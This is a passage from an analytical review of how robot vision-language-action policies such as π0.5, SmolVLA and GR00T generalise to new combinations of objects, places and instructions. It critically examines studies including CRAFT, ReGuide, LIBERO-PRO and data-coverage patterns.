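CRAFT also uses labels that ordinary fine-tuning does not. A vision-language model marks the frame where picking ends and placing begins, and every frame then gets a label such as "place, green plate". The operations must always come in the same order. The labels can't explain the whole improvement, because Yang and colleagues gave the same ones to a comparison policy that trained on each skill separately and then ran the required skills in sequence. That policy reached only 12.7% to 25.7% on the new pairings. In its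 demonstrations of placing on the green plate, the gripper still always held a green cube, so splitting the demonstrations by skill did not break the link between cube and plate.

A more serious qualification is that, in the cube task, the policy trains on the instructions it is later tested on. CRAFT makes its changed instructions only from combinations that nobody demonstrated, and here those are the twelve pairings in the test. The policy never sees a demonstration of a blue cube going onto a green plate, but it does train on that instruction, with borrowed movements as targets.

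CRAFT shows that a designer who knows which combinations a robot will need can teach them without demonstrating them. This is useful because writing an instruction takes far less work than steering a robot arm through a demonstration. But the result isn't yet evidence that the policy would handle a pairing missing from both the demonstrations and the changed instructions. Leaving four of the twelve pairings out of the changed instructions, and testing those four separately, would show whether it can.

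The three-step results raise some doubt even about combinations that did appear in the changed instructions. GR00T succeeded mostly on the only two of the six new combinations in which the plate and button still matched: a red cube with a blue plate and blue button, and a blue cube with a red plate and red button. A policy that had learned to separate the cube's colour from the plate's, but always pressed the button in the plate's colour, would score 2/6, or 33%, close to GR00T's 31.9%.

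All the simulated scores are probably somewhat too high. Yang and colleagues saved six versions of each policy during training and reported the one that scored best on the new combinations, without retesting it on fresh trials. They did this for every method, so this is very unlikely to explain a difference of 60 or 70 points. The three repetitions all tested the same trained policy, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

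### Amplifying the words or moving the arm

Other remedies leave the trained policy as it is and correct its movements during use. Fang and colleagues' method, counterfactual action guidance, compares the movement predicted with the instruction to one predicted from the image alone, and exaggerates the difference:

movement = without words + ω × (with words − without words)

Suppose the image alone would move the arm 10 millimetres to the left, towards a familiar object, and adding the instruction reduces this to 2 millimetres. With ω = 1.5, the movement becomes −10 + 1.5 × 8 = 2, or 2 millimetres to the right. If the instruction doesn't change the prediction, increasing ω has no effect.

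The results fit this limit. In Yang and colleagues' cube task, the method raised π0.5 with LoRA from 46.3% to 66.5% on new pairings. Fully fine-tuned π0 started at 2.8% and reached at most 4.2% across the settings they tried. In Fang and colleagues' own tests, the best version raised the success of π0.5 on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%.

A few demonstrations of the neglected tasks helped more. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene. On a real robot, it then succeeded in 3 of 40 trials on four other tasks. Adding two demonstrations of each of those tasks raised the number of successes to 22, and adding the guidance as well raised it to 30.

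Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, asked which part of the behaviour breaks down. They divide the chance of completing a step into two factors:

P(success) = P(reaches the right object) × P(success, once there)

To estimate how much of the problem lies in reaching the right object, they moved the arm to a suitable position near it and then let an unchanged π0.5 take over. In eight recombined tasks, the share of successful grasps rose from 64.5% to 95.8%. The policy could still grasp the objects, but it often failed to reach a suitable position near the right one.

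The full method, ReGuide, uses a separate program to locate the object named in the instruction. ReGuide adds up the movements in the policy's next chunk of actions to see where the arm is heading. If the arm is heading for the wrong object, ReGuide steers it to a position typical of the demonstrations, but beside the right object, and returns control to the policy. It also corrects a poor angle of approach and helps with the release. In simulation, it raised the success of π0.5 on recombined tasks from 39.0% to 94.5% when the simulator supplied the objects' true positions, and to 87.5% when ReGuide had to find them in images.

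On a real arm, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on three pick-and-place pairings and tested six new ones. The policy alone succeeded in 7 of 60 trials, all with the same pairing. With ReGuide it succeeded in 53, but a separate program then decided where the arm should go, which was the part of the task the policy had been getting wrong. The result is strong evidence about where the policy fails, but little evidence about whether the policy itself can recombine what it has learned.

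The policy's own skill was still necessary with ReGuide. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the policy's movements after the handover with a fixed routine that lowers the gripper and closes it, success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%.

### Policies that coped with swapped objects

An experiment by Xu and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They fine-tuned policies on two real-robot tasks. In one, the robot put items such as a spoon or a red tea bag into a storage box and closed it. In the other, it put a pepper, carrot or aubergine on a plate. Some test instructions swapped the objects, so that the pepper had to go into the box and the tea bag onto the plate. They report almost no drop in success rate.

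Xu and colleagues tested only a few swaps and pooled them with instructions that only used new verbs or nouns. But if swaps made up a third of the trials, failing all of them would have cut the success rate by a third, so the policies must have handled most of them.

Xu and colleagues' own policy is called APT, short for action expert pretraining. Its action expert first learns to predict movements from images without any instruction, and instructions are added at a later stage. The reasoning is that an expert that already moves competently should do less damage to the backbone's knowledge of language. But this can't explain APT's results on the swaps, because an ordinary fine-tuned π0.5 handled them about equally well. APT did better on other tests, such as following a long instruction that joined two tasks, where it succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and π0.5 in none.

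The same pretrained model failed with new colour pairings on two real robots but succeeded on a third. A difference in the fine-tuning data could explain this.

| Real-robot study | Pairings in the demonstrations | Ordinary π0.5 on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Four cubes, each with its own plate | 9 of 60 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three objects, each with its own destination | 7 of 60 |
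| Xu and colleagues | Several objects for each destination | Almost no loss |

In Yang and colleagues' data, one colour word identifies the whole task. In Xu and colleagues' data, any of three vegetables may go on the plate, so the policy also has to use the object's name. Their demonstrations of each task also covered varied instructions and layouts. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues collected only 30 demonstrations per task, while Zhang and colleagues used 250 for five tasks, an average of 50 per task.

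Other differences could matter too. The box and the plate had differently worded instructions, which may have made the destination easier to recognise than a second colour word in an otherwise identical sentence. A pepper and a tea bag also differ in much more than colour. No demonstration put a vegetable in the box, so the data did not link the two groups of objects. Some of the success must therefore have come from pretraining or from how the network represents the task.

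The contrast also appears within Xu and colleagues' paper. They tested π0.5 on LIBERO tasks altered so that the instruction names a different object from the same scene. It succeeded in at most 1% of trials in each of the four groups. Some of those objects may never have been targets in training, which would make the test harder than swapping two familiar targets.

Zhang and colleagues tested APT on their 16 recombined or altered tasks, and it succeeded in 24.4% of trials, compared with 39.0% for ordinary π0.5. Of APT's 195 successes, 187 came from the LIBERO-Goal scene, which training had paired with ten instructions. This supports the idea that policies learn to use the words when the image alone doesn't determine the task. But that ambiguity can't be enough on its own, because π0 and GR00T trained on the same ten tasks and still failed nearly every time to put the wine bottle somewhere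 new.

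## Robot policies that meet familiar objects in new places

The policies in the previous section often failed to put a familiar object in a new place, and robot policies can also fail to find a familiar object in a new place. If the apple is on the left of the table in every demonstration, "grasp the apple" and "go left" require the same movement, so a policy can succeed without recognising an apple. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) weakened this link between object and location step by step, and also held out particular object-location pairings.

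### Five objects on a table

In one simulation, a robot arm is placed in front of an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker, and receives an instruction such as "grasp the mug". The five instructions require much the same movement and differ mainly in where the arm has to go.

The researchers used four levels of randomness. At the first three, each object has its own region of the table, while at the fourth it can be anywhere in the workspace. They fine-tuned two VLA models, SmolVLA (0.45 billion weights) and π0.5 (3.6 billion), separately for each level and tested them at the same level in 100 episodes. To save computing time, they ran π0.5 only on the two hardest levels.

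Each policy received three scores. Success means the gripper holds the named object at the end. Grasping anything means it holds any object at any point. Reaching the target means it ends within 5 cm of the named object.

| Placement | Space for each object | Policy | Success | Grasped anything | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 4 × 6 cm | SmolVLA | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Medium changes | 8 × 12 cm | SmolVLA | 37% | 48% | 93% |
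| Large changes | 12 × 16 cm | SmolVLA | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Large changes | 12 × 16 cm | π0.5 | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| Fully random | 35 × 50 cm | SmolVLA | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Fully random | 35 × 50 cm | π0.5 | 6% | 15% | 16% |

The first level resembles LIBERO, where objects start in regions 2 to 5 cm wide. SmolVLA scores 90% on it, close to its LIBERO average of 87%. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that policies can still grasp objects as placement becomes more random, but lose the ability to match the instruction to the right object.

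The scores only partly support this. With medium and large changes, SmolVLA nearly always reached the target but grasped nothing in about half the episodes, so grasping was the main problem there.

The reaching score should also be compared with that of a policy that ignores the image and always moves to the middle of the named object's region. With small changes, this policy would always end within 5 cm of the target, because the corners of the region are 3.6 cm from its centre. If every position in the region is equally likely, it would score about 73% with medium changes and 41% with large ones. SmolVLA scored 93% and 100%, so it must have used the image to adjust its movements, even if the instruction alone told it which region to go to.

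With fully random placement, a circle of radius 5 cm covers about 4.5% of the workspace, so SmolVLA's 4% is about what a policy would score by moving to an arbitrary spot. When it did grasp something, it picked the named object about one time in six, roughly what chance would give with five objects. The researchers' recordings also show smooth, unhesitating movements towards seemingly arbitrary places. π0.5 reached the target 16% of the time, so it sometimes located the object.

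### Objects in regions they had never occupied

None of these levels holds anything out of training. To test recombination, Emukpere and colleagues returned to small regions and placed each object in only three of the five during training. They then tested SmolVLA with the named object in one of the two regions where it had not appeared.

| Pairing of object and region | Success | Grasped anything | Reached target |
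|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Held out | 0% | 31% | 2% |

On the seen pairings, the arm always reached the target, although the target could be in any of three regions. The policy must have used the image to tell which region the target was in, so it had learned more than a single place for each word.

A policy that picked one of the five regions at random would have reached the target about 20% of the time on the held-out pairings, but SmolVLA reached it only 2% of the time. Training evidently steered the arm away from regions where the named object had never appeared in the training data, much as practice with "not" steered Hill and colleagues' agents towards the wrong object.

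The arm still grasped something in 31% of these episodes, but it never ended an episode holding the named object. The policy therefore fails mainly at choosing where to move the arm. The grasp rate also fell from 57% to 31%, perhaps because a grip suited to a marker doesn't work on a mug. A record of which objects the arm grasped would help to check this.

This result is harder to attribute to the training data than the failures with cubes and plates in the previous section, where each cube had only ever gone to one plate. Here training covered 15 of the 25 pairings of object and region. Each object appeared in three of the five regions, so any two objects shared at least one. The training data therefore contained plenty of evidence that an object's identity doesn't determine its location.

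However, the test covers only one small model, which succeeded just 44% of the time even on familiar pairings, compared with 90% when each object had a single region. It might have recombined better after more training, as Lin and colleagues' agents did. But it already reached the target every time on familiar pairings, so further training on the same data would have put little pressure on it to choose targets differently.

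### When there is nothing to choose

Emukpere and colleagues also simplified the scene by reducing the number of objects. With fully random placement and 10,000 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded 1% or 2% of the time with two to five objects and 15% of the time with only one. The researchers take this as confirmation that the model goes wrong in choosing the target.

The second object disrupted SmolVLA's whole movement, not only its choice of what to grasp. With one object on the table, the policy grasped it at some point in 24% of episodes and succeeded in 15%. With two, it grasped anything at all in 4% and succeeded in 2%. If it had moved as well as before and chosen between the objects at random, it would have grasped something in about 24% of episodes and succeeded in about 7.5%. Even with a single object it failed 85% of the time, so it hadn't yet learned to find and grasp things in random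 places.

The demonstrations may be part of the reason. They came from reinforcement-learning agents that succeeded 85% to 98% of the time, which shows that the arm can do the task. But those agents received the exact position of every object, whereas the VLA models had to work out positions from two camera images. The researchers also kept only successful attempts, which probably contain few examples of an arm correcting a bad approach. For π0.5, they trained only the action expert, so the image encoder never adapted to the simulator's images.

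A cleaner test would be to train a policy until it reliably grasped a single object anywhere on the table, and only then add other objects. Any remaining failures would be much easier to attribute to the policy's choice of target.

### Ten times as many demonstrations

The obvious remedy is more data. Automatic demonstrators made it cheap to produce, and Emukpere and colleagues went up to 100,000 demonstrations.

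| Policy and placement | Demonstrations | Success | Grasped anything | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, medium changes | 500 to 1,000 | 37% to 42% | 48% to 54% | 93% to 100% |
| SmolVLA, large changes | 1,000 to 5,000 | 41% to 48% | 50% to 55% | 100% to 100% |
| SmolVLA, fully random | 10,000 to 100,000 | 2% to 1% | 12% to 10% | 4% to 4% |
| π0.5, large changes | 1,000 to 5,000 | 10% to 18% | 11% to 22% | 60% to 67% |
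| π0.5, fully random | 10,000 to 100,000 | 4% to 6% | 13% to 15% | 11% to 16% |

Each score comes from 100 episodes, so chance could explain any of the five changes in success. It could also explain the drop from 10% to 6% in π0.5's results on the two hardest levels, which also came from different amounts of data (1,000 demonstrations and 100,000).

The flat results with fully random placement show that greater variety doesn't help when the amount of training stays fixed, but they don't rule out a benefit from more demonstrations with longer training. Default training takes 30,000 steps with 128 examples each, or 3.84 million examples. Each demonstration has 50 time steps, so this is nearly eight passes through 10,000 demonstrations but less than one pass through 100,000.

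More demonstrations are unlikely to help much with medium and large changes, because each one still shows the apple in the apple's region, so the shortcut keeps working. They can improve the grasp, which accounts for most of the modest gains in the table.

### Moving objects in LIBERO

These results come from one simulator and one purpose-built task, but several groups have found similar failures by altering the LIBERO benchmark. Those groups mostly took policies trained on nearly fixed scenes and rearranged the objects only for the test, whereas Emukpere and colleagues retrained their policies on varied placements.

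Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that LIBERO's own test scenes differ from its training scenes only by tiny shifts in position. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle had been. These are individual examples, but the success rates are consistent with them. With objects moved in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while π0 and the older policy OpenVLA never succeeded.

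The falls look smaller in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that changes to the layout reduced π0's success rate from 94.2% to 70.4%, and that of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, from 97.1% to 77.1%. But these averages combine scenes with extra objects and scenes with a moved target. Several policies, including π0, lost little when the researchers added objects and much more when they moved the target.

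Fei and colleagues also built a larger training set by replaying LIBERO's recorded movements in scenes with new camera angles, lighting, textures and distractors, and keeping more than 20,000 successful runs. They left out moved targets because they couldn't automatically generate reliable movements for them. After retraining, OpenVLA-OFT's score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera angles, but only from 68.7% to 77.6% with new layouts. Because the new data included extra objects, even the smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean the policy got better at finding moved targets.

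Newer policies score higher on this benchmark but have not solved the problem. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8%, about two percentage points above π0.5, but notes that its method alone does not solve large rearrangements of objects.

### Remembering the scene or remembering the word

A policy that goes to the wrong place may be following the picture or the instruction, and LIBERO's parts help to show which. A policy can identify the task from the scene alone in LIBERO-Object, where each target comes with its own set of distractors, but not in LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene.

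*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares LIBERO-Object with LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT received instructions from other scenes but still carried out the current scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes. When a single policy trained on all parts of LIBERO received unreadable instructions, it succeeded in 100% of episodes in LIBERO-Object and 10% in LIBERO-Goal. Since the policy was the same, the difference must come from the tasks and their training data.

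OpenVLA-OFT can follow instructions where it has had to rely on them. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Xie and Alanwar that the policy switched to another of LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks in 97% of episodes when told to. All ten tasks and the scene were familiar, so the result shows that instructions can select a known behaviour but doesn't show that they can direct the arm to a new place.

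In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from ReGuide's, separated the two kinds of memory in six policies. They kept a LIBERO-Object scene as it was and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to where the scene's original target stood, which the researchers call a scene shortcut. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 took an instruction shortcut, going to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scenes, even though something else now stood there.

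In Emukpere and colleagues' task, any of the five instructions could accompany the same layout, so SmolVLA can't have relied on a scene shortcut. It had to use the word in the instruction to succeed 90% of the time. The same model therefore seems to learn whichever shortcut its training data allow.

### Finding the object and reaching for its old place

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the policies could still locate a moved object. They measured the attention from the object's name in the instruction to each part of the image. In π0 and π0-FAST, this attention did not follow a wine bottle to its new place. In π0.5 it did, but the arm still usually went to the old place.

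The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. The object's name can influence the image features, which then pass the object's location to the action expert, or the action expert can use the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in 200 episodes in which the target had swapped places with another object. The arm reached the moved target 29 times with neither route blocked, 0 times with the image route blocked, and 64 times with the direct route blocked.

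So the policy was already using the object's true location, but the direct route pulled the arm towards the old location. The two routes agree in the original scenes, so an ordinary test would never reveal the conflict. Blocking the direct route in those scenes left 199 of 200 reaches intact.

The researchers turned this into a correction that needs no retraining:

movement = normal + 5 × (normal − image route blocked) − (normal − direct route blocked)

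The formula strengthens the effect of the image route (the first bracket) and removes the effect of the direct route (the second). With moved targets in LIBERO-Object, the formula raised π0.5's rate of reaching the target from 22.0% to 52.6% and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The gains may be a little too high because the test included the starting positions used to choose the formula's settings.

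Counterfactual action guidance, the method from the previous section that exaggerates the effect of the whole instruction, can reduce success here because it strengthens both routes. π0.5 reached a moved tin of soup in 21 of 50 episodes without the guidance but only 5 of 50 with it, mostly going instead to the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

The correction can only amplify what the policy has already located, so it did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right object. The uncorrected π0.5 also did worse when targets were moved farther, reaching all the LIBERO-Goal targets moved by less than 20 cm but only 24% of those moved by more than 30 cm.

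An instruction shortcut of this kind could explain SmolVLA's failure on held-out pairings, though nobody has blocked the routes in that experiment. It can't explain the failures with fully random placement, because the objects then have no usual location for the policy to memorise. Those failures must have another cause, perhaps poor localisation or too little training.

### Why large datasets still contain shortcuts

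Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that such links survive pretraining on many robots and rooms because of how large datasets are usually assembled. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings, joins many smaller datasets, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Each dataset has little variety and overlaps little with the others, so a policy can often predict the task from the background. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on the collection all picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the data.

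Xing and colleagues measure the strength of such a link on a scale from 0, when the camera's viewpoint reveals nothing about the object's position, to 1, when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no viewpoint or position in common, they prove that

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and positions within each dataset, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common positions, every one of the four terms is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. Even then, the viewpoint still reveals which dataset an example comes from, and so which four positions are possible. Removing the link completely requires the datasets to overlap.

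In simulation, policies relied less on the viewpoint when Xing and colleagues increased the variety within each dataset or made the two datasets more similar. But added variety helped only when it was independent of the task. When they raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

They also tested overlap on a real arm. In the training data, one camera position always appeared with one object and a second position with another. π0 succeeded in only 20% of trials when the pairings changed. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, and success on the new pairings of the original two objects rose to 75%. The third object links the two datasets, just as a chain of observed pairs linked blue to ball in the points game. But the new demonstrations also increased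 the amount of training data, so a control with equally many extra recordings of the old pairings would show how much of the gain came from the link.

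## How many combinations a robot has to be shown

Emukpere and colleagues' policies improved little even with 100,000 demonstrations, while Xing and colleagues' robot did much better after extra recordings linked two separate sets of data. The combinations covered may therefore matter more than the number of demonstrations. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the number of combinations in training while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed.

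### Sixty-four tasks for one arm

In the pick-place-press task described earlier, a simulated arm puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks. A simpler version leaves out the button and has 16 tasks. The policy receives each part of the instruction as a separate code, so it doesn't have to interpret a sentence.

Every training set included each object, container and button at least once, so unfamiliarity with any one of them can't explain a failure. The table shows results on the three-part task for different numbers of training tasks. The loss measures the error in predicting the demonstrated movements.

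| Training tasks | Loss on training tasks | Loss on held-out tasks | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00648 | 0.03421 | 0.83% |
| 8 | 0.00663 | 0.01548 | 23.93% |
| 16 | 0.00667 | 0.00756 | 82.29% |

The training loss is nearly the same in all three rows, so it can't be used to predict that the first policy will fail almost every new task. A policy that picked one of the 64 tasks at random and carried it out perfectly would succeed 1.6% of the time, so the policy trained on four tasks did worse than chance.

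Success levelled off at about 16 training tasks in the three-part version and about 8 in the two-part version. A policy trained on the orthogonal set, whose 16 tasks include every pair of values once, had a 78.2% success rate on the other 48 tasks. A policy trained on all 64 tasks had a 78.6% success rate on those same 64 tasks.

These two policies were trained on the same total number of demonstrations, so the second had fewer of each task. The researchers had 300 demonstrations per task and limited the total to what the smallest training set, with four tasks, could supply. That is at most 1,200, or 75 per task for the orthogonal set of 16 tasks and about 19 for the full set of 64. The result therefore shows that 16 well-chosen tasks can be as useful as 64 when data are limited. Adding demonstrations of the other 48 might still help. When the researchers varied the total, the orthogonal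 set did better at small and medium sizes, and its lead shrank as the total grew.

All these demonstrations came from a motion-planning program. Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on human demonstrations of nine of the 27 combinations in a similar task. It succeeded in 11.67% of trials on those nine and 12.96% on the others. They call the similar rates preliminary evidence of generalisation. The rate on new combinations is above the 3.7% expected from choosing at random and moving perfectly, but the rate on the training combinations was so low that it left little room for a drop on new ones.

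### Three ways for the test to differ from training

To explain why coverage matters, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the generalisation gap, here the difference between the average loss in the test and in training:

size of gap ≤ M × (first shift + second shift + third shift)

M is the largest possible loss. Each shift is the sum of the absolute differences between training and test probabilities, so it is 0 if the two distributions match and 2 if they don't overlap.

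The first shift concerns one part of the instruction on its own, such as the object. Suppose one object appears in half of the training instructions and each of the other three in a sixth, while all four appear equally often in the test. The shift is 1/4 + 3 × (1/4 − 1/6) = 0.5. It would be zero if each object were as common in training as in the test.

The second shift is in which container and button appear with that object. In the diagonal set, the first object always appears with the first container and the first button. In a test that covers all 64 tasks equally, only one in 16 of the tasks with the first object also has that container and button.

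In the third shift, the complete instruction stays the same, but the situations and movements that go with it change. For example, the objects might start on the left of the table in training and on the right in the test, so the same instruction requires a different reach.

An upper bound limits how large the gap can be, but a large bound doesn't mean that the gap is large. The second shift illustrates this. If training covers B of the 64 tasks equally often, with each object in the same number of tasks, and the test covers all 64 equally, then

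second shift = 2 × (1 − B/64)

This gives 1.875 for the diagonal set and 1.5 for the orthogonal set. But the loss always lies between 0 and M, so the gap can't exceed M anyway. The bound adds no information until the second shift falls below 1, which takes more than 32 tasks, whereas the policies already did well with 16.

The second shift also does not depend on which pairs of values the training set covers. Suppose that in a set of 16 tasks, every object is paired with every container, but each container always appears with the same button. A policy trained on this set could ignore the button word, yet the second shift is 1.5, the same as for the orthogonal set. Wang and colleagues say that covering pairs reduces this shift, but in this calculation only increasing the number of tasks reduces it. The bound is useful as a list of what can go wrong, but the case for covering pairs depends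 on the experiments.

### Familiar pairs in unfamiliar tasks

Each held-out task contains three pairs: object with container, object with button, and container with button. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 55 different selections of tasks and counted how many of these pairs had appeared in each policy's training tasks. Among policies with the same number of training tasks, success generally rose with the number of pairs seen in training. The effect was clearest with 12 training tasks or fewer.

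Comparing sets of the same size rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that larger sets both contain more pairs and train better policies, but it doesn't show how the pairs help. A policy that has seen the right object go into the right container can copy most of that episode and change only the button at the end, which requires less recombination than building the whole task from separate parts. The researchers add that longer tasks may require training to cover groups of three or more values.

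In the two-part version, performance levels off at about eight tasks, close to the minimum of seven needed to meet the linking condition described earlier. Among sets that include every object and every container, the share that link all the values is 0% with six tasks, 71% with seven and 93% with eight. If linking is what matters, policies trained on randomly chosen sets should improve sharply at about seven or eight tasks.

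The comparison is only suggestive, because the condition applies to sums and a robot's movements are not sums. The same calculation also gives a minimum of 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 tasks for the three-part task, well below the 16 or so at which success levelled off. A direct test would compare sets of eight tasks that differ only in whether they link the values. In the unlinked set, two of the objects could go into each of two containers, and the other two objects into each of the other two.

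### Skills that the instruction fails to select

To find out whether a policy trained on the diagonal set lacked skills or had them but misapplied them, Wang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Its success rate on tasks outside the diagonal rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch with the same total amount of data did much worse.

The rise points to reusable skills, not zero-shot recombination, because the demonstrations included every formerly held-out task.

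Fine-tuning on only the 16 orthogonal tasks is a better test of recombination, because at least 44 of the 60 formerly held-out tasks still had no demonstration. The researchers report a similar improvement. With 16 or 32 demonstrations, the orthogonal set also gave better results than randomly chosen tasks. Counterfactual supervision, which Yang and colleagues used for cubes and plates, addresses the same weakness by pairing old movements with new instructions.

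Fine-tuning lowered success on the original diagonal tasks. A policy first trained on the orthogonal set also became worse at new tasks after fine-tuning on one demonstration of each. Wang and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the 64 demonstrations.

### When a later instruction limits an earlier action

In pick-place-press, the correct button doesn't depend on the object or the container. In another task, the second step constrains the first. The arm has to put two objects into two different containers, but the instruction names only the second object's container. If the second object must go into the blue container, the first can go into any other container. The policy therefore has to use the end of the instruction to carry out the first step.

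The pairing of the first object with the second object's container matters most here. One version has 36 tasks and 12 such pairs. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 12 tasks each time, covering 12, 9, 6 or 4 of the pairs. With fewer pairs, policies succeeded less often on held-out tasks and more often put the first object into the container meant for the second. With only four pairs, policies also grasped objects less reliably, perhaps because the names of the two objects had become linked in training.

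Success on the training tasks, by contrast, rose as the number of pairs fell, probably because each remaining pair had more demonstrations and so was easier to learn. A designer who chose a training set by success on the training tasks would therefore have picked the worst one for new tasks.

Showing the policy only the instruction for its current step can make recombination easier. The researchers built such a policy with a program that tracks the true state of the scene and selects the active part of the instruction. In pick-place-press, this policy coped well with new combinations even after sparse training, because it never saw the button word while grasping and so couldn't learn to depend on it.

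In the dependent task, the same restriction removes information the policy needs, because the instruction it receives while handling the first object doesn't indicate which container the second object must go in. If that container is equally likely to be any of the four, as in a larger version with 48 tasks, any container the policy chooses for the first object has a one-in-four chance of being the forbidden one. More demonstrations can't reduce this chance, because they don't reveal the later instruction.

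A policy that received the full instruction made this mistake much less often when training covered all the relevant pairs, but it still had trouble with the task as a whole. In one check, a policy succeeded in 62% of trials on training tasks and 16% on held-out ones. The task is hard partly because the demonstrations show several acceptable containers for the same instruction. In a separate test with one object, success fell from 71% to 50% when the instruction didn't name the container.

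The other instructions still affect the scene when they are hidden, because where the arm starts moving towards a button depends on which container it has just used. Yang and colleagues' policy that learned each skill separately may have failed for a similar reason.

### Which variations to collect

The attributes in an instruction specify the robot's task, but others, such as the height of the table, affect how the robot has to do it. Gao and colleagues had a real arm put a fork into a container and varied five attributes: the fork's type and position, the container's type, and the table's height and surface. They specified the task with a goal image instead of words.

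Each of the five attributes had four values, so there were 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The researchers collected ten demonstrations for each of 16 combinations, chosen using either the L pattern, which is built around one standard scene, or the stair pattern. Sixteen is the smallest number of combinations that could determine a sum of five parts, one for each attribute, since 1 + 5 × 3 = 16.

They then tested the L-trained policy on scenes that differed from the standard scene in two attributes. It had also trained on BridgeData V2, a large collection of robot recordings. The table shows its successes out of nine for each pair of attributes.

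| | Fork type | Container | Table height | Table surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork position | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Fork type | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Container | – | – | 5 | 6 |
| Table height | – | – | – | 4 |

The total is 59 out of 90. A policy trained with the same amount of new data but without variation scored 22, so the earlier recordings alone were not enough.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, the robot succeeded in 32 of 36 trials (89%) with pairs of attributes that included the type of fork, compared with 27 of 54 (50%) with all other pairs. The forks were similar enough to need much the same grasp. Gao and colleagues conclude that combinations are generally easiest when at least one attribute affects only appearance, but their totals don't show this clearly. The table's surface is the only such attribute here, and the robot succeeded in 23 of 36 trials (64%) with pairs that included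 it, compared with 36 of 54 (67%) with the rest.

The worst pair, fork position and table height, supports the researchers' more specific explanation. Both attributes change where the arm has to reach, so a new combination of the two can require a grasp that no demonstration contains. It makes sense to collect extra demonstrations for combinations like this and to vary attributes such as fork type separately.

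In a harder test, the robot operated in two other kitchens, with new surfaces, lighting and background objects. Some of these differences require the policy to extrapolate as well as recombine.

| New data | Earlier data used throughout | Earlier data used only for pretraining | No earlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair | 31 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| L | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| No variation | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 | Not reported |

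The best policy succeeded in 77.5% of trials. Gao and colleagues compare this with 27.5% for a policy trained without the earlier recordings, but that policy used the L pattern. The stair policy trained without the earlier recordings never succeeded in the new kitchens, so the stair pattern's advantage depended on having them. Continuing to train on the earlier recordings alongside the new ones also worked better than using them only at the start.

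In simulation, the researchers could compare more ways of choosing combinations. Five attributes with ten values each gave 100,000 possible combinations. The stair pattern was the only method that clearly beat choosing at random, and the only one that improved much when the number of demonstrations doubled from 500 to 1,000.

How evenly the familiar pairs of values are spread may matter as well as how many there are. The stair pattern does better than the L pattern even when both cover the same number of pairs, as in the real-robot experiment, where each covers 70 of the 160 possible pairs. Every pair in the L pattern includes at least one value from the standard scene, while the stair pattern also pairs other values with each other.

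Varying some attributes in the training data can also make a policy more sensitive to changes in others. Without the earlier recordings, the L and stair policies each succeeded in 9 of 15 trials with new distractors on the table, while the policy trained without variation succeeded in all 15. Gao and colleagues suggest that the varied data may have introduced accidental correlations with factors they hadn't controlled. With the earlier recordings added, all the policies succeeded in all 15 trials.

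### Letting failures choose the next demonstrations

The L, stair and orthogonal patterns fix the training combinations in advance. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, instead chose combinations based on where the robot failed. For a task of picking up and placing real objects, they sorted the objects into a grid of four kinds of surface by four kinds of shape. They began with demonstrations for the four diagonal cells, tested the policy on all 16, added demonstrations where it did badly, and retrained it. After four rounds, the demonstrations covered seven cells.

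That is again the minimum set by the linking condition, although the procedure doesn't aim for links. When it has demonstrations at two opposite corners of a rectangle in the grid, it provisionally treats the other two corners as covered. This assumes more than we could infer even if colour and shape values simply added together. In the earlier points game, if a red cube is worth 5 and a blue ball is worth 8, we can work out that a red ball and a blue cube are worth 13 together, but not how much each is worth. The next round of tests can catch cases where the assumption fails.

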